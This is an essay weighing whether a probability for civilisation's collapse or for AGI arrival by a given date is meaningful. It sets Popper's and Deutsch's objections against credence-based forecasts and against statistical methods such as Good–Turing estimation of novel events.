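# Can the probability of a civilisation-ending catastrophe before 2100 be estimated?

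## What is being asked, and what would count as a meaningful answer?

Astronomers, philosophers, risk analysts and trained forecasters have published estimates of the probability that civilisation will end this century, and some charities use these estimates to help decide where to spend their money. A school of thought based on the philosophy of Karl Popper holds that no such probability exists. Its members make the same objection to forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual work, will arrive.

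In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for AGI and offered prizes for essays that would change them. One entrant objected to giving probabilities at all, writing that to say how likely AGI is by a given date is "prophetic", much like saying how likely it is that something will wipe out civilisation before the century ends. The entrant argued that odds belong to games such as poker and chess, which have a finite set of possibilities, whereas people keep inventing things that nobody had foreseen. The argument and its vocabulary come from the physicist David Deutsch. As Times Higher Education's review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* explains, he separates prediction, which reasons from present knowledge, from prophecy, which would need knowledge that nobody has yet created.

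Nick Beckstead, who wrote the fund's announcement, offered the figures that provoked this as a personal view. Beckstead put the probability of AGI at 20% by 1 January 2043 and 60% by 1 January 2100. Beckstead also gave a 15% probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential because it has lost control of AGI. The two forecasts that the entrant compared were therefore already linked. Beckstead gave no figure for AGI by 2070, but it has to lie between 20% and 60%. Multiplying that range by 15% gives a probability between 3% and 9% that AGI arrives by 2070 and such a catastrophe follows. This estimate depends on the AGI forecast, so anyone who rejects that forecast must also reject the estimate.

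The two sides, however, defined AGI differently. Beckstead's definition is met when, for any job a person can do, some program does it for $25 an hour or less, or when AI changes the world as profoundly as such programs would. The entrant means a mind with creativity, free will and consciousness. Cheap programs could do all office work before anyone had settled whether they were conscious, in which case Beckstead's AGI would have arrived but the entrant's might not have. The entrant also wrote that programmers are not even close to building such a mind. This can be read as a remark about present ignorance, but anyone who plans around it is using it as a forecast.

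Other critics of the fund accepted the practice but disputed the number. Ted Sanders, for example, put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at under 1% in the title of an essay that GreaterWrong lists under *future fund worldview prize*. FTX went bankrupt within weeks of the fund announcing the prize, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023), another funder, then asked the 2043 question again and offered $225,000 in prizes, compared with the Future Fund's offer of up to $1.5 million for a single essay.

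### Which catastrophe?

"Civilisation-ending" can mean at least four things. *Extinction* is the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot recover; surveys often count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. *Collapse* means that states, trade and the supply of food and power break down, perhaps for a century or permanently. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity. Most forecasting surveys set the threshold at more than 10%, or about 800 million people today.

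Extinction is one form of both existential catastrophe and global catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than either. A collapse is not an existential catastrophe if people rebuild within two centuries, and a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe but could arise without a collapse. A nuclear war that starved half the world would be a global catastrophe, quite likely a collapse, and almost certainly not extinction. If someone gives such a war a probability of 10% and thinks one in a hundred such wars would cause extinction, those same beliefs imply a 10% probability of global catastrophe from such a war and a 0.1% probability of extinction from one.

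*Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020) argues for this reason that anyone who quantifies these risks has to account for severity. Writers in the field still use the terms loosely. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and used "existential risk" to cover extinction, collapse and any major catastrophe commonly associated with these. The philosopher Toby Ord's much-quoted estimate of one in six is for existential catastrophe over a hundred years, which is a different probability from a survey's figure for extinction by 2100, although the two look comparable.

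Martin Rees's fifty-fifty odds show how easily people mistake an estimate of one event for an estimate of another. Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave the odds in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. A 2018 Salon headline, *British astrophysicist warns humanity has 50 percent chance of surviving the 21st Century*, applied them to humanity. The trade description of the American edition gives them as the odds that "our species" will survive. Even Beard and colleagues, who wrote to improve how such figures are handled, list Rees among those who estimate the overall probability of human extinction.

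Rees, however, wrote that the odds are no better than even that "our present civilisation on Earth" will last to the end of the century. The sentence appears in Goodreads' *Our Final Hour Quotes*, a page of passages that readers have copied out, and in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review by the environmentalist Crispin Tickell. When the interviewer for Vision's *Our Fragile Future* called those odds of survival horrendous, Rees replied that they were odds for civilisation, and that it was unlikely that everyone would die. He had in mind a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. His newspaper article from the same spring, *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), describes one route to such a setback, in which individuals with powerful technology cause one outrage after another until the disruption is so pervasive that "society corrodes and regresses".

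Careless journalists are only partly to blame for the misreading. The subtitle at the head of the philosopher A. C. Grayling's review, *Apocalypse Now*, asks whether the human race will survive the century, and Tickell's review lists the book with a subtitle about a 50-50 threat to humanity's survival. Just after giving the odds, Rees also writes of technology foreclosing life's "human and posthuman future", which does sound like extinction.

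Even with the right wording, it is unclear what event Rees meant. A civilisation could survive a setback on the scale of a nuclear war, so the sentence in the book and his explanation in the interview describe different events. The risk also depends on the period. If, for illustration, the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance over the 97 years from 2004 to 2100 would mean about 0.7% a year, and people who reached the end of 2026 unharmed would face about 41% over the remaining years. Rees also may not have meant the figure as a measurement. He told Vision that the odds indicate he is "very open-minded" about whether things will improve or end in some kind of catastrophe, but in the same interview he called it optimistic to rate something as bad as a nuclear war as unlikely.

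### Chance, frequency and credence

A probability of one half can mean different things. The probability that an atom of radium-226 will decay within the next 1,600 years is about one half, whatever anyone believes about it. This is a *chance*, a probability that belongs to a process in the world. In a large country, a little over half of newborns are boys. This is a *frequency*, the number of cases of one kind divided by the total. Rees's fifty-fifty is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim. Beard and colleagues note that degrees of belief dominate the study of existential risk, while frequencies are more common in public health.

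Beckstead acknowledged in the announcement that the fund's figures were "fair betting odds" and did not rest on detailed models with strong empirical support. Someone with a credence of 20% in AGI by 2043 would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then. The rules of probability require only that a person's credences be consistent with one another. Suppose the same person gave only 10% to AGI by 2100. An opponent could sell them the 2043 ticket for 20 cents, buy a 2100 ticket from them for 10 cents, and gain at least 10 cents whatever happened, since any AGI that arrives by 2043 has also arrived by 2100. Credences of 20% for 2043 and 60% for 2100 are consistent, but so are credences of 1% and 2%.

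There is only one twenty-first century, so a catastrophe that ends civilisation during it has no frequency of its own. Records of past events cannot yield the risk either, because the most severe catastrophes have never happened, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's page on Baum's paper. Records do help in estimating some components of the risk, such as asteroid strikes, but even there a short record can mislead. Beard and colleagues imagine asteroids of a certain size that hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of observation would most likely contain no hit (0.996^100 is about 0.67), and someone who relied only on the observed frequency would conclude that the risk was zero.

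The idea that such a catastrophe has an objective chance is harder to dismiss. One-off events can have chances. The decay of a particular atom, for example, has one because a physical law covers it. Nobody has such a law for how governments, laboratories and lone fanatics will behave over seventy years, and much of the dispute is about whether there could be one.

Anyone, by contrast, can have a credence, or degree of belief, about anything, so the existence of one proves little. In the Bayesian account, a person starts from a prior credence and revises it as evidence comes in, multiplying the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people give civilisation's end priors of 1% and 50%, then learn something twice as likely if civilisation will end as if it will not. Their credences rise to about 2% and 67%. With plenty of evidence,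 their credences would eventually converge, but evidence about the end of civilisation is scarce, and Beard and colleagues warn that priors therefore carry disproportionate weight in this field.

The entrant was right if the point was that AGI by 2043 and the fall of civilisation have no frequency, but Beckstead had never claimed that they did. People marry and start companies on credences about events that will happen once, so the entrant was plainly wrong if the point was that nobody can have such credences. A more troublesome complaint, between these two, is that the credence exists but others learn nothing from it except the state of mind of the person who holds it.

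### Four tests for a number

To answer that complaint, a probability has to do better than sincerity. Four requirements seem reasonable:

1. It concerns a definite event with a definite deadline, so that people looking back could agree on whether the event had happened.
2. A method connects it to evidence, and other people can repeat the method, or at least find the step at which they disagree.
3. Some observation could count against it, whether of the event itself or of something else that the same method predicts.
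4. It helps somebody to decide, in that a sufficiently different number would lead to a different choice.

Beard and colleagues have already graded estimation methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility and utility. They include accessibility because small research groups have to be able to afford the work, but affordability has no bearing on whether the resulting number is meaningful.

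The event being forecast is definite only if the conditions assumed in the forecast are specified. People who take a warning seriously may act to reduce the threat, so a forecast that allows for their reaction estimates something different from one that doesn't. Beard and colleagues assume "business as usual", meaning that people reduce risks about as much as they did when the forecaster made the estimate. They suspect that this assumption generally leads forecasters to overestimate the danger.

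Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, concluded that none of the estimates of human extinction then in circulation rested on a rigorous and suitable methodology. In 2020, Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Tickell, for example, doubted Rees's fifty-fifty odds because he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense". That faith may be justified, but neither writer sets out any steps of reasoning that the other could dispute.

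Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". This applies fully to forecasts of extinction, but less to forecasts of collapse or global catastrophe, because survivors could check whether those came true. It doesn't apply to a forecast of AGI by 2043, unless the AGI kills everyone.

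The Future Fund's estimate was the most useful. The fund announced in advance that it would pay $500,000 for an argument that moved its probability of AGI by 2043 down to 10% or up to 45%. Beckstead explained that changes of that size would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work, which involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Baum also wants analysts to design their work to support decisions, not as an academic exercise. Rees's odds are a call to pay attention, but a reader who accepts them still does not know whether to spend more money on the threat from viruses or from nuclear weapons.

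### Unknown, too uncertain, unknowable

We can lack a usable probability for different reasons. Before astronomers had tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, the probability that one would strike this century was *unknown* in the ordinary sense, and observations have since provided much of the answer. A probability can also be *too uncertain to be useful*, which depends on the decision it is meant to inform. If honest analysts can only narrow the probability to between one in a thousand and one in three, that range is too wide to settle whether to spend a tenth of the world's income on prevention, but it is enough to justify a precaution that would be worth its price at one in ten thousand.

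A probability is *unknowable in principle* if no method, and no evidence anyone could gather beforehand, would ever produce it. The entrant claims this about the probability of catastrophe, but many bad estimates don't establish it, because Tonn and Stiefel's verdict fits a young and careless field as well as one attempting the impossible. Nor does the claim follow from the fact that nobody can foresee the outcome. Physicists can't say when a given radium atom will decay, yet they know the probability that it will do so within a year or a thousand years. The critics therefore need an argument that ideas nobody has had yet rule out a probability for the outcome, not just a prediction of it.

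## Why do Popper and Deutsch say that no such probability exists?

The argument began as an attack on Marxism. Popper gave the name *historicism* to theories that claim to have found laws of historical development and that foretell the next stage of history from them, as Marx foretold the fall of capitalism. By 1935 he had worked out why he thought historicism a poor method. In the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism* he went further and claimed to have refuted it, "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation has five steps, which *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay about the preface, sets out in nearly Popper's own words:

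1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no scientific theory of history from which to predict it, as physicists predict from theirs.
5. Historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

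The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper wrote that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, someone who had described the internet in 1957 and explained how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

*Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the inference to the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not know what later generations would learn about producing food. Marx's forecast did not account for the new knowledge in his own book, which described capitalism's weaknesses and so gave capitalists the chance to remedy them.

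Popper argued that even a better social science could not predict revolutions the way astronomers predict eclipses, centuries ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that scientific predictions are normally conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". An astronomer can predict Y unconditionally by adding that X is in fact the case. Over long periods, this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is close to being one, but human society changes quickly and doesn't repeat itself. Extrapolating a trend doesn't solve the problem, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it.

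Popper wrote that his argument refutes historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence the events. He accepted that economists, for instance, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument therefore has almost no force against a forecast of an eclipse and a great deal against a forecast of how people will generate electricity in 2100. How strongly it applies to the survival of civilisation depends on how much new ideas will affect that survival, and nobody can settle that by logic.

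### The predictor that cannot predict itself

Popper admitted that finding the second step convincing was not the same as proving it. He said he had a proof, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Suppose an engineer asks a computer at noon to print a full description of the state it will be in at one o'clock. The computer has to take account of its present state and everything it will do in the next hour, including calculating and printing the description. Every line it prints adds to what it has to describe. It cannot finish before one o'clock, and by then the description is no longer a prediction. A faster computer would not help, because it would have more steps to describe. Popper applied this result to societies. The people who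 would forecast a society's discoveries are part of that society, so he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

The proof is one of several related arguments. Takács, who defends a version of it, traces it to two papers that Popper published in 1950 and to the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an observer outside the universe from a predictor that is part of it. They argue that even if the present fixes every future event, only the outside observer could foresee them all. For example, if a lamp switches on whenever a machine in the same room announces that the lamp will be off, and off whenever the machine announces that it will be on, the machine cannot announce the lamp's state correctly. The biologist John Maynard Smith reached a similar conclusion in *The Open Universe*, a review of Popper's book in the London Review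 of Books. He argued that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information.

These arguments concern forecasts that are complete or certain. Rummens and Cuypers, for example, define predictability from within as the ability to predict *all* future events. The computer that cannot print its exact state at one o'clock can still predict that it will be running then. The proof also allows it to estimate the probability of this, which would be 99.7% if three in a thousand machines of its type broke down in any given hour.

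### Is future knowledge unknown only by definition?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is merely true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later and do not have now, then nobody has it now. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will fail to answer some exam questions because it is impossible to know the answers one doesn't know. Students can't answer questions whose answers they don't know, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. In the same way, the definition cannot show that anything remains to be discovered, or that the discoveries will matter.

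This objection is logically correct, and it damages Popper's claim to have settled the matter by logic alone. But it does little to help anyone who wants to forecast the century, because the missing premise is easy to supply from experience. The Mises Wire essay itself grants that past generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount, and says the same will probably happen again. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that future knowledge is "in substantial measure" inscrutable today, with the main exception of what people will find out about the past. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* reports work arguing that future innovations in goods and services cannot be predicted even in principle.

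However, anyone who applies Popper's argument to the year 2100 must assume from experience that knowledge will keep growing and shaping events. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account calls this "extremely likely", which is a probability judgement about the future course of human history. A critic who relies on that judgement as a premise cannot also say that all such judgements are meaningless.

A second weakness is that people can know something about a discovery without having made it. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Knowledge also affects history only when people accept and use it. Whether they do depends on what they need and can afford, which is sometimes easier to foresee than the discovery. Someone in 1940 who had no idea what an effective polio vaccine would contain could still have predicted that parents would want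 one.

McDonough points out that the argument's first step is about *human* knowledge and its second is about *scientific* knowledge, so the third doesn't strictly follow. McDonough uses this gap to defend Oswald Spengler, who claimed an intuitive grasp of the destiny of cultures. The accompanying example is persuasive even to someone who doesn't believe in destinies. A woman repeatedly ruins her relationships just before the wedding, learns from a therapist exactly why she does it, and then does it again. New knowledge doesn't easily change some human behaviour, and if wars come from behaviour of that kind, a forecaster who cannot foresee the science of 2080 may still know something useful about the risk of war.

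Deutsch in effect rewrites the second step to cover every kind of knowledge, including moral, political and aesthetic knowledge, which closes the gap in the wording. This change does not address the point about behaviour, which bears on how strongly knowledge influences history.

Some philosophers would worry that Popper's conclusion rules out social science. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that a claim adds to scientific knowledge only if it withstands tests of predictive success. By that standard, there would be no social science if nobody could predict anything about society. Popper avoids this result because he allows conditional predictions. But if those are allowed, a risk analyst can offer one too, such as the probability that a nuclear war would kill most people if one began.

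### From predictions to probabilities

Popper criticised confident forecasters. Deutsch extended the criticism to forecasters who admit they don't know what will happen and give odds. When the podcaster Joe Walker asked him in *Against Bayesianism* why the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle, Deutsch answered with an example from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Someone in 1900 forecasting the future energy supply could not have included nuclear power, because radioactivity was a recent discovery and nobody knew it could be a source of energy.

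The second half of the example is better. It shows that knowing one future idea is not enough when other ideas, including mistaken ones, will determine what people do with it. Suppose somebody had told the forecaster in 1900 that nuclear power was coming. The forecaster might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil from the middle of the century, and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. This would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 could have foreseen an environmental movement that would stigmatise nuclear energy.

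In a March 2011 talk to a society of transhumanists in Oxford, Deutsch argued that the concept of probability does not apply to the future of humanity, because forecasters do not know what outcomes are possible, what steps would lead to them, or what options people will have along the way. He contrasted this with Russian roulette. A player who spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a one in six chance of dying, and nothing the player thinks of after pulling the trigger will change that. (One in six is also Ord's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.) People threatened by a plague or an asteroid, however, can think of new ways to protect themselves.

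Deutsch made the same complaint to Walker about an image used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing things to drawing beads from an urn. White beads are beneficial inventions, and a black one destroys civilisation. Deutsch objected that every white bead reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people more resilient, so the calculation implied by the image is a mistake. That is a good reason to reject an urn with fixed contents, but not, by itself, to reject probability. If each white bead removed exactly one black bead, anyone who knew the starting numbers could still work out the odds. To reject probability, Deutsch also has to claim that nobody knows any such rule, which he does believe.

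Deutsch accepts forecasts that follow from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while it still explains what it is supposed to explain. He calls these predictions, to distinguish them from prophecies. (Popper used the word *prophecy* differently, and called even the forecast of an eclipse an "unconditional scientific prophecy".) Deutsch's favourite example of explanatory reasoning comes from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that there are more icebergs in the far south than in the far north, that icebergs break off glaciers, and that glaciers form on land, so there must be a southern continent.

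Deutsch also thinks that probabilities have to come from explanations. A player who has seen three aces dealt can calculate the chance that the next card is the fourth, because the player understands the physical process of shuffling. Observed frequencies give probabilities when such a process produces them, but are otherwise misleading. He therefore makes an exception for asteroids from the asteroid belt, since astronomers can calculate the probability that one will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. He thinks there is no way to estimate that probability for objects from the distant Oort cloud or from other parts of the galaxy.

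Walker then asked whether figures such as Ord's one in six should help to decide which risks to address, and Deutsch replied "absolutely not". Walker called these figures "base rates", but a base rate is a count of past cases and Ord's figure is a credence. Deutsch had not read all of Ord's book and thought much of it well argued, but he said that some of it "is just lost behind the mist of prophecy".

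Deutsch more or less holds himself to the same rule. When Walker reminded him of a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* about people achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, he said that if he had put a date on it, that was a prophecy and he should not have done so. He stood by the weaker claim that biologists know of no law limiting the human lifespan.

### The supposed bias towards pessimism

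Deutsch also told his Oxford audience that when people seriously try to extract unknowable answers from existing knowledge, their forecasts will lean towards bad outcomes. An obvious reason is that forecasters can account for existing problems but not for solutions nobody has thought of yet. Malthus, whom Deutsch used as an example in the talk, fits this explanation well.

But nobody in 1900 could have put nuclear weapons on a list of dangers either. Unknown ideas include unknown ways of killing people, and leaving those out makes a forecast too optimistic. Forecasts that ignore unknown ideas are too pessimistic on balance only if new knowledge removes more danger than it creates. Deutsch believes that it does. He told Walker that a little more knowledge would have saved every civilisation that has perished and that none perished from too much science. He may be right, but this is a judgement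 about whether unknown ideas will tend to raise or lower the risk, and it seems hard to reconcile with the view that nothing can be said about the odds.

Deutsch's own account of the past doesn't support a constant bias towards pessimism. He told Walker that people who speculated about the future in the nineteenth century were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it, and that pessimism set in during the twentieth century because the intellectual climate changed. If so, the limits of knowledge don't explain the pessimism.

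Besides, anyone who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it. If a careful forecaster estimates a 50% chance of catastrophe and then learns that careful forecasters always overestimate the risk, the forecaster should lower the estimate. The probability must be below one half, even if the size of the error is unknown. But an estimate can be too high only if there is a true probability for it to exceed. If no such probability exists, Rees's odds are meaningless and cannot be called pessimistic.

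Deutsch could answer that he means forecasts of particular events, and that most predicted famines, for example, do not happen. That claim is coherent, and people can check it. It is also a claim about how often past forecasts were wrong, which is the kind of evidence a forecaster would use to adjust the next one.

### Which premises survive?

Put together, and with its hidden steps written out, the extended argument runs roughly as follows.

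1. Whether civilisation survives until 2100 depends partly on knowledge that people will create before then.
2. Nobody can know now what that knowledge will contain.
3. So nobody can predict whether civilisation will survive until 2100. *(Popper's argument ends here.)*
4. Nobody can list all the ways the century might go, or all the options people will have.
5. An event has a probability only if a good explanation of the process behind it supplies one.
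6. No explanation can supply one for a process that depends on ideas nobody has had.
7. So the survival of civilisation until 2100 has no probability, and any number for it is prophecy.

Lines 4 to 6 are meant to get from "nobody can know the content of future ideas" to "the outcome has no probability". They come from Deutsch; Popper's proof does not include this step, and he might not have accepted it. In *The Open Universe*, which also contains the proof, Popper argued that the future is not fixed and proposed a theory of *propensities*, objective probabilities that belong even to single events. On that view an event can be unpredictable and still have a probability, as the decay of a radium atom does.

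The first three lines of the argument hold, though in a weaker form. Something people learn in the next seventy years will very probably affect whether civilisation survives. Nobody can know the content of that knowledge in advance, though people can sometimes foresee its general character, as those who predicted television did. So nobody can now be justifiably certain of the outcome. No serious estimator of these risks disputes this, since anyone who gives a probability such as "one in six" already accepts that the outcome is uncertain.

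Line 4 is true, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. A fire insurer cannot list all the ways a house might burn down, and new products keep adding to them, yet the insurer can give a decent probability that a house will burn down next year. It does this by dividing the possibilities into fire and no fire, and looking at the claims from many thousands of houses. We can likewise divide the possibilities for civilisation into surviving until 2100 and not surviving, but we don't have thousands of other civilisations to look at. This shortage of comparable cases would hamper the estimate even if nobody ever had another new idea. Whether a reasoner can sensibly set aside some probability for routes to catastrophe that nobody has imagined is a harder problem, with its own literature.

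The two sides disagree mainly about line 5, which is reasonable as a statement about chance, as Deutsch means it. He told Walker that it is a "terrible mistake" to treat probability as an attribute of how we think about a pack of cards when it is an attribute of the pack. But Ord and Beckstead offered credences, which people can hold and bet on whether or not any physical process has a matching chance. Deutsch needs an argument that such credences are worthless, and line 5 is only a reason not to call them probabilities.

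Deutsch takes an argument against credences from a result that Popper and the philosopher David Miller proved in the 1980s. Suppose someone rolls a die. Before anyone looks, the probability of a six is 1/6. Learning that the number is even raises it to 1/3, so a Bayesian says that the evidence supports "six". Popper and Miller look at the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, which they take to be "if the number is even, it is a six". Before the evidence, this was true for four of the six faces (one, three, five and six), a probability of 2/3. Afterwards, it is true for one of the three remaining faces, a probability of 1/3. So the evidence has lowered the probability of the part that it didn't already imply. Deutsch concludes that evidence cannot build up support for a general theory in the way Bayesians suppose.

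The example itself uses valid probabilities throughout, and a gambler who refused to move from 1/6 to 1/3 would lose money. The result concerns how evidence supports hypotheses. It may undermine credences in theories such as relativity, but it gives no reason to think that a credence in an *event*, such as a six or a war, is meaningless. Deutsch said he knew of no quarrel with Bayesian decision theory, in which people choose by weighing outcomes by their probabilities. If he rejects credences about the future, it is unclear where those probabilities would come from in most decisions.

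Deutsch's own examples show that the claim in line 6, that no explanation can supply a probability where new ideas matter, is too strong as it stands. He observes that a forecast of Mars's orbit holds only if nobody moves Mars, and that nobody can know which parts of the future will be affected by human knowledge. Asteroids are a more pressing case, because he wants people to learn to deflect them. The calculated probability of an impact in the next thousand years is therefore conditional on nobody deflecting the asteroid, and the actual probability depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, just as the fate of civilisation does.

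His answer for Mars is sensible: the forecast is reasonable because it would take extreme changes in the human condition for anyone to move a planet. He is judging how far new ideas are likely to interfere, without knowing what those ideas are. Risk analysts want to make the same kind of judgement about epidemics and wars, where it is much harder to make well.

Deutsch even praises a forecast of the end of the Soviet Union. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik argued in *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* that it would not, and Deutsch credits him with explaining why it could not last and with being "only five years out". (It broke up at the end of 1991.) The events depended heavily on what people in Moscow and elsewhere came to think. If a good explanation could support a forecast there, then the growth of knowledge does not make every large question about the future of human society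 unanswerable.

New ideas make the future harder to predict, but how much harder depends on how far ahead we look and how fast things are changing. Deutsch himself says that people in a static society could predict that their great-great-grandchildren would suffer from the same diseases, provided the society lasted. The seven lines of the argument would apply equally if "2100" were replaced with "the end of next week", since people will have new ideas by then too. Yet hardly anyone would accept that civilisation's survival until next week has no probability, or that one half is as good a figure for its collapse as one in a million. Somewhere between next week and 2100, a forecaster's grounds for an estimate become very weak, but we can't work out where from the argument.

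The conclusion in line 7 therefore holds for chance, at least for now. We can calculate probabilities for a revolver or a pack of cards from an explanation of how they work, but nobody has such an explanation for a civilisation-ending catastrophe. Anyone who presents one in six as a measurement of chance is prophesying in Deutsch's sense. By Walker's account Ord does not do this, since he stresses that the figure is only meant to be of the right order of magnitude. The conclusion does not hold for credences. The critics have shown that a credence about 2100 must rest partly on possibilities that nobody can describe, which is a reason to distrust it, but they have not shown that all such credences are equally good.

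## Can anyone give a probability to something nobody has thought of?

A spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can predict with great confidence that Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, will beat the local club champion, even though she can't predict his next move. If she could, she would play as well as he does. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a harder case, in which Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and would guess the same next move for either of them. His belief that Kasparov is better means that he gives a higher probability to the final positions in which Kasparov has won, and he can do this without describing any of the vast number of such positions.

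The result of Kasparov's game depends on plans he will find at the board, which nobody has thought of when the game begins. Chess federations can still estimate the result. Under their usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points, counting a draw as half. The sixth line of the critics' argument rules out a probability wherever new ideas matter. Chess is a counterexample, as are the asteroids that people may learn to deflect.

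A defender of Deutsch can reply, with some force, that chess is a special case. A game has three possible results, the spectator knows Kasparov is trying to win, and Kasparov has played thousands of games. The people whose ideas will decide whether civilisation survives do not all want the same thing. Somebody who designs a vaccine and somebody who designs a pathogen may both surprise us, and neither has a rating based on past results. The chess example shows that we can forecast a result without knowing the moves, but that forecast depended on a record of earlier games.

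### Counting what has turned up only once

Statisticians have a method for cases where the list of possible results is unknown. Sandy Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, starts from a traveller in new terrain who comes across a giant panda, having never suspected such an animal existed. A Bayesian revises prior credences, and the traveller had none about pandas. But she could have had a belief about how often new kinds of animal would turn up.

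The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose a naturalist in an unfamiliar wood records ten birds: three crows, three robins, two wrens, one heron and one hawk. Only the heron and the hawk are kinds seen once, so the estimated probability that the eleventh bird will be of a new kind is 2/10, or 20%. The method is named after Alan Turing, who noticed during his wartime codebreaking how informative such counts can be, and his statistical assistant I. J. Good, who published on it in 1953.

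Suppose one of the ten birds, picked at random, had arrived last. Only the heron or the hawk would have been new to someone who had seen the other nine, so the probability that the last bird was new is two in ten. The eleventh bird is in nearly the same position as the tenth, so its probability of being new is estimated to be about the same.

This works only if each of the ten was equally likely to have come last, that is, if the order of the observations carries no information. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*. Under it, two records with the same birds in a different order must have the same probability. Since the naturalist can't name the kinds beforehand, Zabell applies the condition to patterns of repetition, such as "a first kind, then a second, then the first again". Any two patterns have the same probability if they contain the same number of kinds seen once, the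 same number seen twice, and so on.

Zabell mentions that Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used such methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, including those he never wrote down, and later to test whether he wrote a newly discovered poem.

Ten birds is a small sample, and the answer depends a good deal on the rule. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed an older rule in 1838, which Zabell explains with an urn that starts with one black ball. Someone draws balls at random, returning each coloured ball with another of the same colour, and the black ball with one of a new colour. After ten draws the urn holds eleven balls, one of them black, so the probability of a new colour is 1/11, or about 9%. Zabell shows that this rule follows from a standard mathematical way of representing ignorance about the kinds, so it is less arbitrary than it looks. But the rule can also be changed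 to make the black ball more likely to be drawn. If it is two and a half times as likely to be drawn as any one coloured ball, the probability is 2.5/12.5, which is 20% again.

A more general rule has two adjustable numbers. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the probability that the next observation is new as

(α × kinds found so far + θ) / (observations so far + θ).

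θ is the weight of the black ball, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much past surprises raise the probability of more. If α is 0.5 and θ is 1, the ten birds give a probability of 3.5/11, or 32%. So three defensible rules give 9%, 20% and 32% for the same wood.

The rules also differ in the long run. Under De Morgan's rule, the probability that the next observation is new shrinks towards zero, but in a similar model by the philosopher Theo Kuipers it does not. Someone who believes, as Deutsch does, that discovery has no end would have a reason to prefer Kuipers's model. Even under De Morgan's rule, small probabilities add up. A person who has seen 100 birds would give a probability of about 1% that the next is a new kind, but exactly 50% that at least one of the next 100 is.

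### From birds to inventions

Schipper opens by asking how a researcher, a funding agency or humanity should form beliefs about whether the next idea will be truly novel, and mentions the study of existential risk as a field that needs such beliefs. He justifies exchangeability by assuming that people organise and fund research in the same way in every period. That assumption fits the years since 1900 poorly, because there are far more scientists now. Inventions also build on one another, so the order of discoveries carries a great deal of information. For example, nobody could have made a hydrogen bomb before a fission bomb, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

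The estimate also depends on what counts as a new kind, which isn't always obvious. If the naturalist can't tell herons from hawks and writes "large bird" for both, no kind appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate drops from 20% to zero. Biologists have reasonably settled ways of sorting birds into species, but historians of technology have no comparable way to decide whether a new method of editing genes is a new kind of invention or a variant of an old one.

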